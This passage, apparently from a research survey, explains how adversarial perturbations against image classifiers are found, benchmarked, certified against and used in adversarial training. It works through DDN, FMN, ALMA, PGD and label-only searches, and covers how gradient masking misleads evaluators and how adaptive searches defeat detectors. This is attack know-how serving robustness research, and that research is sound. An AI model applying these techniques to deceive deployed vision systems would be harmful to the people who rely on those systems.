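The method can also look for a change that produces a more confident error. Replacing max(lead, 0) with max(lead, −κ) keeps the penalty active until the wrong class is ahead by κ. Repeating the search with larger values of κ shows how much larger the change must be as the error becomes more confident.

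### Adjusting the radius

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their method, called Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps the perturbation at a set ℓ2 length, or radius, and changes the radius according to whether the model is currently wrong:

```
δ = 0, radius = 1
repeat:
    if the model is wrong at x + δ: radius = radius × 0.95
    otherwise:                      radius = radius × 1.05
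    g = gradient of the loss at x + δ, scaled to length 1
    δ = δ + step × g
    rescale δ so that its length equals the radius
    clip x + δ to the legal range
return the smallest δ that fooled the model
```

The gradient sets only the direction of each step, so it does not matter that cross-entropy gradients vary widely in size. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks to 0.01 by the end of the run.

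On the parabola, this search can leave the point where DeepFool stops. Suppose it has reached (0, 0.1), just off DeepFool's answer. With a step of 1, it continues as follows:

| Step | Radius | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.21 | 0.63 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.45 | 0.91 | −0.39 |
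| 5 | 1.71 | 0.71 | 1.13 | −0.57 |

The score is negative from step 2 on, so the radius keeps shrinking while the point moves towards (1.5, 1.22). The radius can shrink to about 1.32 before the model is right again. After that, it moves up and down around the boundary. Shrinking the radius once and then widening it once multiplies it by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the search still tightens slowly.

The small offset in b was needed because the gradient on the axis has no b component, so a run that starts exactly on the axis stays there. This is one reason to repeat a search from several random starting points, as Carlini and Wagner recommend for their own method.

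DDN needs much less computation than the penalty method. On handwritten digits, DDN used 100 gradient computations per image and reached an average perturbation within 5% of the size that Carlini and Wagner's method reached with about 54,000. It processed the 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under ten minutes.

DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their method, FMN, uses the lead instead of cross-entropy, and estimates the radius from a linear approximation until it finds its first error:

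radius = ‖δ‖ + lead / ‖gradient‖

The way to measure the gradient's size depends on the norm, as it does for the weights of a linear score. At the start of the circle example, the formula gives 0 + 5/6, the length of DeepFool's first step. After the model's first error, FMN shrinks and widens the radius as DDN does, by a percentage that falls during the run. Whenever the model is wrong, FMN also lowers the radius to the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, if the radius is still larger than that. *HO-FMN* (2024), a follow-up on tuning FMN's settings, instead starts with no limit on the radius, so that the search can explore freely in its first steps.

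FMN also enforces the radius differently from DDN. DDN stretches a short perturbation to the full radius, whereas FMN only shortens those that exceed it. Pintor and colleagues found that, for norms that favour changing few values, stretching makes it harder for the search to explore nearby points.

### Fixed budgets, and how to get a minimum from them

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget search. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, each step moves every pixel value by a small amount in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result so that no value differs from the original by more than ε, and then clips the image to the legal range. The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow's group, is a single step of this kind of size ε.

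Rony, Hafemann and colleagues explain why searching within a fixed size limit is easier than searching for the smallest harmful change. A simple formula can pull a perturbation that exceeds the limit back inside it. A minimum-norm search needs to move a correctly classified image to the nearest wrongly classified one, and no formula does that.

Running PGD at several budgets gives an approximate minimum. On the circle, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, PGD reaches (1.5, 0), where the score is −1.75, so it succeeds. Halving the interval each time gives:

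| Budget | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.9375 | 1.03125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score within the budget | −1.75 | 1.06 | −0.48 | 0.25 | −0.12 |
| Error found? | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

After five runs, the margin lies between 0.94 and 1.03. The lower end is reliable here only because PGD finds the true lowest score on such a simple shape. On a neural network, only the upper end would be certain.

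Running the attack repeatedly in the halving search takes a lot of computation. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) used this search with APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step sizes. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 5,300 forward passes through the network per image, and as many backward passes to compute gradients. Their own minimum-norm method used 1,000 of each.

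A tester can estimate a robustness–perturbation curve by running a search at the same few budgets on every image. Scionis and colleagues did this with AutoAttack, a standard set of four searches, at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. They took nine of those budgets from distances that minimum-norm searches had already found, so the AutoAttack curve relied partly on those searches. The curve describes the whole test set but doesn't give an exact distance for any one image.

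Scionis and colleagues also turned APGD into a minimum-norm search called APGDmin. It keeps APGD's gradient steps but gives each image its own radius, initially set using the same linear estimate as FMN. The radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success and widens after a failure. The step size grows and shrinks with the radius. At set checkpoints, the search can halve its step size and return to the best adversarial example found so far. For the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, a single run replaces the series of runs at different budgets.

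### Adjusting the weight during the run

Carlini and Wagner's penalty can also work without a separate search over its weight, c, if c changes at every step. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to minimise its size plus the weighted penalty. The other raises c while the model is right and lowers it once the model is wrong. The first player needs a smooth penalty to get a gradient, but the second can respond directly to whether the model classifies the input correctly.

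Their full method, primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD), also treats size separately, because gradient descent works poorly on some norms. The ℓ∞ norm, for instance, depends only on the largest change. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent on it reduces one large value while another grows, then switches back and forth between the two. PDPGD takes a gradient step on the penalty alone, then applies an exact shrinking rule for the chosen norm, called a proximal step. The table shows what each norm's rule does to the perturbation (0.50, −0.05, 0.20) at a strength of 0.1.

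| Norm | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Move every value 0.1 closer to zero, stopping at zero | (0.40, 0, 0.10) |
| ℓ2 | Shorten the whole perturbation by 0.1 | (0.41, −0.04, 0.16) |
| ℓ∞ | Lower only the largest values | (0.40, −0.05, 0.20) |
| ℓ0 | Erase values below √(2 × 0.1), about 0.45 | (0.50, 0, 0) |

ALMA, a method by Rony, Granger and colleagues, adapts the weight using the augmented Lagrangian, an established technique from constrained optimisation. Its penalty is a curve that gets steeper the further the model is from an error, and at each step the weight moves towards the curve's current slope. With ALMA's starting settings and a weight of 1, the slope is 2.125 if the model is 0.5 short of an error and 0.44 if it is already wrong by 0.5. In longer runs, ALMA moves the weight a tenth of the way to the slope, so it becomes 1.11 or 0.94. In one run on a handwritten digit without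 this smoothing, the weight jumped around and the final perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 2.13, compared with 1.71 with smoothing. If ALMA has found no error and is making little progress, it makes the whole curve steeper.

ALMA measures the violation as the lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change this ratio, so a model cannot appear more robust just because its scores are on a larger scale.

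### Changing as few pixels as possible

The ℓ0 norm counts changed values, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. Shrinking a change from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't affect the count, which drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. Trying every possible set of pixels is feasible only for the smallest images.

Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel available and remove them one at a time. They run their ℓ2 search and estimate how much each pixel contributes to the error by multiplying its change by the gradient. They then freeze the least useful pixel at its original value and search again with the rest. When the search fails, they return the last set that worked, though a smaller set of different pixels may exist. An earlier method, JSMA, instead adds pixels in pairs, and on an ImageNet picture it would have to compare about 2³⁶ pairs at every step.

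FMN and PDPGD set small changes to zero during the search. FMN keeps only the largest changes, and its current radius is the maximum number of values it can change. PDPGD uses the ℓ0 rule in the table above. For colour images, Matyasko and Chau apply this rule to whole pixels, so changing a pixel's red, green and blue values together counts as one change.

σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation, the sum of δ²/(δ² + σ) over all values, where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09, so the total is close to the true count but has a usable gradient. The method also sets changes below a cut-off to zero. It raises the cut-off while the model is wrong and lowers it while the model is right, much as DDN adjusts its radius. Scionis and colleagues rely mainly on σ-zero for ℓ0: in the smallest of their test suites it gets 3,200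 of the 4,000 queries per image. A query is one forward or one backward pass.

### Searching with a perceptual measure

In a penalty method, replacing the norm with a perceptual measure is simple in principle, because it requires only the gradient of the new distance. The search then minimises the LPIPS or colour distance between the original and altered images, plus the penalty for a correct label. Rony, Granger and colleagues ran ALMA this way with both LPIPS and CIEDE2000.

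Methods built around a radius are harder to adapt to LPIPS. Halving a perturbation that is twice as long as its ℓ2 budget brings it exactly to the limit, but may not halve its LPIPS distance, and no simple formula gives the nearest image within an LPIPS budget. The linear distance estimates in DeepFool and FMN also depend on properties of norms that LPIPS lacks.

The search also gets slower and harder to set up. LPIPS needs its own neural network, so each step runs two networks instead of one. Measures also differ widely in scale, so a step size that suits one can be useless for another. For CIFAR-10 images, ALMA's median perturbation was about 3.7 in ℓ1 but 0.006 in LPIPS. ALMA chooses its first step so that the distance rises by a preset amount, but someone still has to pick that amount for each measure. Complicated formulas are also easy to implement incorrectly. Rony, Granger and colleagues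 checked the published code of another CIEDE2000 attack and found errors that produced wrong distances and gradients.

A perceptual search looks for changes that fool the model while keeping the measured distance low. These can include changes that people can see but that have a low measured distance anyway. A low LPIPS distance found this way is therefore weaker evidence that a change is invisible than the same distance for a change that was not optimised to lower it.

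### Finding a whole set of trade-offs

All the methods so far return one perturbation per run. *Adversarial Example Generation using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization* (Suzuki, Takeshita and Ono, 2020) instead searches for a set of perturbations that balance harm and size differently. A perturbation stays in the set unless another is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

In the linear toy model, for example, a change with an ℓ2 size of 1 can bring the score to 0, and one with a size of 2 can bring it to −5. The search keeps both because the first is smaller and the second lowers the score further. It discards a change of −1.25 to b alone, which also brings the score to 0 but has a size of 1.25.

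Suzuki and colleagues use an existing algorithm, MOEA/D, which splits the problem into many smaller ones. Each has its own weights for the harm and size of the change and keeps one candidate image.

1. The algorithm starts with random perturbations, plus the unaltered image as the extreme case of zero size.
2. To make a new candidate, it takes one perturbation, adds a scaled difference between two others, and makes some random changes.
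3. It runs the model on the new image and measures each objective.
4. If the new candidate does better under the weights of a related problem, it replaces the candidate there.
5. After a set number of rounds, the candidates that no other beats form the result.

The method uses no gradients, so the objectives can be almost anything a developer can compute. In one version, Suzuki and colleagues minimise the number of changed pixels and the total change as separate objectives, while requiring the model's confidence in the correct class to stay below a threshold. In another, they apply transformations such as rotation to the altered image and minimise the average confidence in the correct class, how much that confidence varies, and the size of the change. They include the variation because an image with a low average confidence could still fail to fool the model at a few angles.

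The whole set is useful when developers have not yet decided how large a change to guard against, or how bad an error must be to count. For a steering model, the set might show that a faint change shifts the angle by one degree and a slightly stronger one shifts it by ten. An engineer could then use these results to choose a threshold. The set also supplies test images at many strengths. It is less useful when the harm is already fixed and gradients are available, since a single minimum-norm search can find the smallest change much faster. Suzuki and colleagues promise more varied adversarial examples than earlier methods produce, but not better ones.

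### When only the decision is visible

Matyasko and Chau describe a method by Brendel and colleagues for a tester who can submit images to a model but sees only the final label. The method starts from an image whose label is wrong for the original, such as a picture of something else, and makes random changes that bring it closer to the original. It keeps a change only if the label is still wrong.

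A search needs more queries when the tester has less access to the model. With full access, one backward pass gives the gradient for every value in the image. A tester who sees only the scores could estimate the gradient by nudging each value in turn, which takes 3,072 extra queries for a 32-by-32 colour image. With labels alone, most nudges change nothing the tester can see, so the tester must first locate the boundary where the label changes. Halving the search interval ten times locates that boundary along one direction to within a thousandth of the starting interval. Doing that for 3,072 directions would take more than 30,000 queries for a single gradient. Practical methods sample random directions instead, but still commonly use thousands of queries on one image. Matyasko and Chau note that restricting the random changes to smooth wave patterns reduces the number of queries, because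 there are fewer directions to try.

A decision-only search can be worth running even on a model whose gradients are available. Gradient searches should almost always find the smaller perturbation. If the decision-only search finds a smaller one, the model is probably masking its gradients, and the distances from the gradient searches overestimate the size of the smallest harmful change.

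## How close does a search come to the true minimum?

Any distance that a search finds is an upper limit on the margin, so it is either right or too large. On the parabola, DeepFool found a distance of 2 when the boundary was only 1.32 away, which would lead a tester to count that input as safe at a budget of 1.5. Testing more images does not fix this, because errors in the same direction never cancel out.

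Researchers can compare a search with other searches, which may find closer adversarial examples. They can also try to prove that no closer one exists, but so far that works only on fairly small networks.

### When the gradient misleads the search

The largest errors come from gradient masking, in which the gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Masking can be unintentional. For example, multiplying the toy score 3a + 4b − 5 by ten makes it 50 at (2, 1). A two-class model usually turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which for s = 50 is so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so both the loss and the gradient computed from the rounded value are 0. A search on this loss never moves, and a careless tester would call the model robust at any budget. However, the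 score still has a gradient of (30, 40), and one step in the opposite direction reaches the boundary.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on models that read paper ballots, found zero gradients of this kind in two networks after training. The networks were often so confident that the computer's limited-precision arithmetic rounded the gradients to zero. A modified loss based on differences between scores avoided the problem. On a third network, the search's success did not rise steadily with the budget. This is a warning sign that the search may be missing adversarial examples, because a larger budget allows everything a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can never go up as the budget grows.

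Other defences make the loss too rough for a search to follow. The defence "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" randomly processes its input before classifying it. When researchers plotted the loss around an image, the surface was spiky and full of false low points. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, though one significant false low point remained. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), two existing tests, including this plot, would have given strong evidence that the defence's original evaluation was untrustworthy.

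Another warning sign is a search that does better with less access to the model. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it, which is meant to remove any perturbation. With a compression model called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.7% under standard conditions and 78.8% under a white-box PGD search. A black-box search reduced accuracy to 48.8%, and a search adapted to the compression step reduced it to 1.0%. Some other compression models, which reconstruct more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under adapted searches, so a defence of this type need not rely on masking.

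A search is "adaptive" if its designers built it to defeat a particular defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used adaptive searches to defeat all ten of the published detection methods they tested. One method, by Grosse and colleagues, retrained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples from a strong search that was not designed to evade the detector. When Carlini and Wagner searched against the retrained network itself, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. The detector had learned to recognise the output of one search, which is much easier than recognising every adversarial example.

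Adaptive searches can also be weak. Carlini and Wagner report that attacking a defence with the most obvious loss function often made the defence look much more robust than it was. A failed adaptive search is better evidence than a failed standard search, but it still proves nothing about the margin.

### Comparing searches on equal terms

Inventors of new searches usually report that theirs beat older ones. But they use different models, query limits and versions of the code, so their claims are hard to compare. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 searches for AttackBench, taken from six public libraries and the inventors' own code. They ran the implementations on five CIFAR-10 networks, and ran a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks.

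The benchmark allowed each search at most 2,000 queries per image and stopped any search that reached the limit. It kept the best adversarial example found at any point, because many implementations return only the last one. The limit makes the comparison fair but puts slow searches at a disadvantage. Carlini and Wagner's penalty method normally uses many more steps, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it.

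They then scored each search against the "attack frontier", which takes the smallest distance that any search found for each image. The score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index, compares areas under robustness–perturbation curves:

index = (box − area under the search's curve) / (box − area under the frontier's curve)

Both areas extend only to the budget at which the frontier's curve reaches zero. The box is the area under the curve of a search that never succeeds, which equals that budget multiplied by the clean accuracy.

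Suppose a model classifies three images correctly. Search A finds adversarial examples at distances 1, 2 and 4, and search B finds them at 2, 1 and 3. The frontier is 1, 1 and 3, so the areas stop at 3 and the box is 3 × 1 = 3. When the model classifies every image correctly at the start, the area under a curve is the average distance, counting any distance above 3 as 3.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | Index |
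|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 1 | 2 | 4, counted as 3 | 2 | (3 − 2) / (3 − 1.67) = 0.75 |
| Search B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 |
| A and B together | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 1 |

The cut-off limits the penalty for a poor result on the hardest image. Search A would still score 0.75 if it had found nothing for image 3.

More importantly, "optimal" here means the best result from any search in the pool. Suppose search C joins the pool and finds an adversarial example at 0.5 for image 1, but does no better than the others elsewhere. The frontier's area drops to 1.5, and the joint score of A and B falls from 1 to 0.89, although neither search has changed. If every search in the pool misses the same nearby example, the index won't show the miss.

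On CIFAR-10, the top scores were 98.4% for σ-zero under ℓ0, 93.2% for PDPGD under ℓ1, 92.9% for DDN under ℓ2 (tied with APGD), and 97.6% under ℓ∞ for a version of APGD that aims at several wrong classes in turn. None reached 100%, so even the best search under each norm missed some closer examples that others found. PDPGD scored only 39.3% under ℓ0, which shows that a search can do well under one norm and badly under another. Nearly all the top-ranked searches ignored the size of the gradient when choosing how far to step, and none kept a fixed step size.

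The choice of code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its inventors' version and about 26% in the ART library. ART's version started from five random points instead of one, so it used up its queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2 on ImageNet, the inventors' version scored only 36.2%, against 95.9% for another library's version, which used a different loss by default. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. One implementation of FMN crashed while enforcing the ℓ0 limit, and one of DeepFool failed on images with certain labels. A reassuring result from a well-known search may therefore reflect the library's default settings rather than the model's robustness.

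### Combining searches

Different searches do best on different images, so running several and keeping the smallest perturbation gives a tighter estimate. Scionis and colleagues worked out which combination performs best for a fixed number of queries. Their pool had seven minimum-norm searches, each with variants that start from random points or aim at one of the nine most likely wrong classes. Their procedure starts with no searches and repeatedly adds queries where they raise the index most per query. It produced ensembles that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue the same run later.

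The best ensemble of searches need not include the best single search. DDN, the top ℓ2 search in AttackBench, is missing from all three ℓ2 ensembles, presumably because the searches in them already did well on the images where DDN does well.

Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles using 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The average index differed by less than 0.4 percentage points between the two groups, so the choice was not specific to the first 17. They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models, both over the whole curve and at the single budget that AutoAttack's users normally report. These are the results for 12,000 queries:

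| Norm | Index at least as high as AutoAttack's | Robust accuracy at least as low at the usual budget | Average advantage at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 points |

The ℓ2 result is the most convincing, because the ensemble did better on both measures and did so on most models with only 4,000 queries. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model that kept 20.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard test, and 15.5% under the ensemble, so nearly a quarter of the robustness AutoAttack reported was not real.

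The ℓ∞ result is much weaker. AutoAttack did slightly better at the usual budget, and the differences in the index were tiny, such as 99.62% against 99.75%. The straight lines between AutoAttack's ten measured points also run above the true curve wherever it flattens as it falls, which makes AutoAttack look worse than it is and could account for some of the smaller gaps. The largest ensemble always used more queries than AutoAttack, which used between 192 and about 7,000 per image depending on the model and norm, but the ensemble yields the whole curve.

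Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that neither the ensembles nor the index can be trusted on a model that masks its gradients, because every search in the pool relies on gradients. AutoAttack includes a search, Square, that doesn't use them. A developer testing an unfamiliar defence would do well to add a search like Square and an adaptive one.

### Which model is more robust?

Whole curves show that rankings of defences depend heavily on the chosen budget. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations kept 70.3% robust accuracy, while one trained against three norms together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network led. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 at ten budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten networks moved by at least two places.

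Some of those changes happen at perturbation budgets that a given application can ignore. For example, a developer worried about hidden perturbations has little use for the part of the curve where perturbations are visible. The crossing matters when it falls within the range the threat model allows.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under a "defence frontier", which uses the largest distance among all the models for each image. This ratio, the Defence Optimality Index, gave very different rankings under different norms. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, the table shows the top-ranked one for each norm and the one trained against three norms together.

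| Trained against | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

On ImageNet the picture was better, with three networks from one research group near the top under all four norms.

An area is an average, so it can conceal the worst cases, which safety often depends on. Suppose model P has margins of 1 and 3 on two images, and model Q has margins of 2 on both. The defence frontier is 2 and 3, and both models score 0.8. But on the first image, P fails at half the perturbation that makes Q fail.

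To save queries, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new model's curve, but the established model's curve is also an upper limit, and a search outside the pool might lower it further. To prove that one model is more robust than another, a tester needs a distance below which the better model cannot fail.

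### Proving that no closer example exists

A certified bound is a perturbation size below which the decision provably cannot change. The true margin lies between this bound and the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation a search has found. If a proof rules out errors below 0.8 and a search finds one at 1, the margin is between 0.8 and 1.

Exact verification finds the true minimum. It works on networks made of ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged (on) or replace a negative one with zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear formula, and its nearest boundary is easy to find. The difficulty is that a network with 72 such units has up to 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, patterns, although a verifier can rule out most of them without checking each one.

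Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used exact verification to check how close a leading search, Carlini and Wagner's method, comes to the true minimum. Their network had about 20,000 weights, with 24 units in each of three layers, and classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. Carlini and Wagner's method supplied a starting distance. A verifier called Reluplex then either found a closer example or proved that none existed within a given distance. They repeated this step, halving the interval that contained the minimum each time, until it was narrower than 0.001.

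Under ℓ∞, the search found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. The true minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the distance the search found, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller because the gradient at first led away from the nearest example. Starting from random nearby points did not help much, but a small step towards the nearest example was enough to point the search in the right direction.

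These figures come only from the 38 of 90 cases that Reluplex finished. Under ℓ1 it finished 6 of 90. The unfinished cases may also have been harder for the search, so the 12% may not hold for them. The result is also old, and both the search and the network are very different from current ones. It is still valuable because it measures the error directly, which the comparisons between searches cannot do.

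Exact methods still slow down steeply as the number of network units they must check grows. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) fixed a perturbation size and looked for the lowest lead that the correct class could have over a chosen rival. Only units that a perturbation of that size could switch on or off need checking. On small CIFAR-10 networks, when more than about 120 units needed checking, an exact solver typically took about a hundred times as long as their method, and many runs reached the 2,500-second limit. Their method tightens upper and lower bounds on the lowest lead and can stop when the gap between them is small enough.

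Li and colleagues also found that PGD's lowest lead was about 0.2 above the true minimum on average, compared with 0.003 for their own search. Each PGD run took only about two thousandths of a second, so the result is weak evidence of what PGD can do, but it does show that a quick run can end well above the minimum.

### Certified bounds for larger networks

For larger networks, verifiers replace exact methods with bound propagation. They start with the range of allowed inputs and compute, layer by layer, limits on each unit's output. If the smallest lead these limits allow for the correct class is still positive, no allowed input can change the decision.

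A verifier can lose precision by tracking only the range of each unit's output. Suppose a network has a single input x and two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x, and the lead is 1.5 minus the sum of their outputs. That sum is the absolute value of x, so the true margin from x = 0 is 1.5. If x can move by up to r, each unit can output anything from 0 to r. A verifier that keeps only these ranges must assume that both units could output r at once. Its lower limit on the lead is 1.5 − 2r, so it certifies a margin of only 0.75, half the true one.

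Modern verifiers instead bound each unit's output with a straight line in x. The first unit's output is at most (r + x)/2 and the second's is at most (r − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the sum is at most r, which gives the exact margin of 1.5. In a deep network, the lines fit less well and the errors accumulate. On ten MNIST images, Li and colleagues found that a leading method, α-CROWN, underestimated the lowest possible lead by an average of 0.47 at an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, and by 35.5 at 0.1.

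The standard methods give especially loose limits for the ℓ2 norm because they treat each value separately, which replaces the round set of allowed perturbations with the box that encloses it. For n values, the corners of the box are √n times as far away as the true limit, or about 55 times for a 32-by-32 colour image. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits from the round set directly, adding one parameter per layer. It was tested on 200 images with a CIFAR-10 network of 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, at an ℓ2 size of 8/255. Earlier bound-propagation methods proved between 2.5% and 6% of the images safe, while SDP-CROWN proved 63.5% safe. PGD found no error on 72.5%, so 9% of the images were neither proved safe nor successfully attacked.

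The researchers had trained that network to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its output can change and makes the network easier to verify. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also addresses networks without such training. Its method tracks how each layer stretches and rotates the set of possible values, and splits hard cases into smaller ones. The table gives its results for the large network from 2025 and for five others.

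| Network | Images | ℓ2 size | Proved safe | No error found by PGD | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvLarge, small Lipschitz constant | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.5% | 72.5% | 2 points |
| CNN-small ADV | MNIST | 0.25 | 96.5% | 98.5% | 2 points |
| CNN-small NOR | MNIST | 0.15 | 86.5% | 98% | 11.5 points |
| CNN-small NOR | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 61.5% | 75.5% | 14 points |
| CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 49% | 63.5% | 14.5 points |
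| CNN-A-Adv4 | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 42% | 53% | 11 points |

This is fast progress, since the 2025 method had proved only 9% of the images safe on CNN-A-Adv. The remaining gap is only partly due to the verifier, because PGD alone is a weaker test than an ensemble, and a better search might find errors in some of the unknown images.

The perturbations are very small, though. Changing one colour value of one pixel by eight steps out of 255 gives an ℓ2 size of 8/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a seventh of a step. Even 32/255 is a quarter of the 0.5 that testers normally use for ℓ2 searches on CIFAR-10, and certified bounds tend to loosen as the perturbation grows. The images are also small. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and neither of these two verification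 papers attempts one. For the ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues ranked, the published distances are upper limits on the true minimum, with no certified lower bound.

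## How are the examples used to harden a model?

Adversarial training teaches a model the correct labels of adversarial examples. It repeats the search for these examples for every batch of training images, because each weight update moves the decision boundary, and an image that fooled the model before the update may not fool it afterward.

### The min–max problem

Madry and colleagues published the standard form in 2018. It chooses the weights that minimise

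average over training inputs x of [ the highest loss at x + δ, for any δ of size up to ε ]

The part in brackets is a fixed-budget search, and the minimisation around it is ordinary training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, describe the procedure as a loop:

```
for each batch of labelled training images:
    for each image x in the batch:
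        δ = result of a PGD search for the highest loss within ε
    g = gradient of the average loss at the altered images,
        with respect to the weights
    weights = weights − learning rate × g
```

*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) uses common settings for CIFAR-10: an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, ten PGD steps of 2/255, batches of 128 images, and 110 or 200 passes through the training set. Each update therefore takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

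In this procedure, only the budget ε limits how perceptible the changes to an image are. A budget that is too large makes the changes easier to see, and it may also alter what the image shows, so that its label is no longer correct. For both reasons, *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, lowers the budget to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue.

### Learning from the nearest error

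A single budget treats all inputs alike, although their margins differ widely. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed in *MMA Training* that if the budget is smaller than an input's margin, the model is still right at the worst point within the budget, and lowering the loss there raises a lower limit on the margin. If the budget is larger, training raises only an upper limit, and the margin itself can shrink.

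Suppose an input lies 0.1 from the decision boundary, the perturbation budget is 0.5, and the correct class's score trails the highest score by 4 at the worst point within that budget. A training update that cuts this deficit to 3 lowers the loss, but the model still misclassifies that point. The same update may have moved the boundary out to 0.15 or in to 0.08.

Ding and colleagues' alternative, max-margin training, enlarges each input's margin directly until it reaches a chosen limit, d_max. It minimises

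sum over correctly classified inputs of max(0, d_max − margin) + β × (ordinary loss on misclassified inputs)

where β balances the two parts. The difficulty is that the margin comes out of a search, so it is not obvious how to change the weights to increase it. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitably small step that lowers the loss at the shortest successful perturbation does increase the margin.

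Training the toy classifier 3a + 4b − 5 on an adversarial example widens its margin at the point (2, 1). The nearest boundary point in ℓ2 is (1.4, 0.2), at distance 1. One gradient ascent step of size 0.1 on the score at that boundary point changes the weights to 3.14 and 4.02 and the constant to −4.9. The score at (2, 1) is now 5.4 and the weight vector has length 5.10, so the margin grows from 1 to 5.4/5.10 ≈ 1.06.

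In a neural network, the method finds the boundary point approximately. It runs PGD with a budget equal to the distance it last recorded for that input, then uses binary search along the direction PGD found to locate the boundary. DDN or another minimum-norm search could also find this point. The training loss gives two-thirds of the weight to these boundary points and one-third to the unaltered images. Without the unaltered images, the loss became so flat around each training image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

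Ding and colleagues used DDN to track the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After standard training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training with a limit of 3. The difference is probably smaller in ordinary use, because a budget of 2.5 is five times the usual one. The table gives their results for ℓ∞. TRADES is a rival method that trains on the ordinary loss plus a penalty for outputs that change under perturbation.

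| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
| Standard, budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Standard, budget 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Max-margin, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
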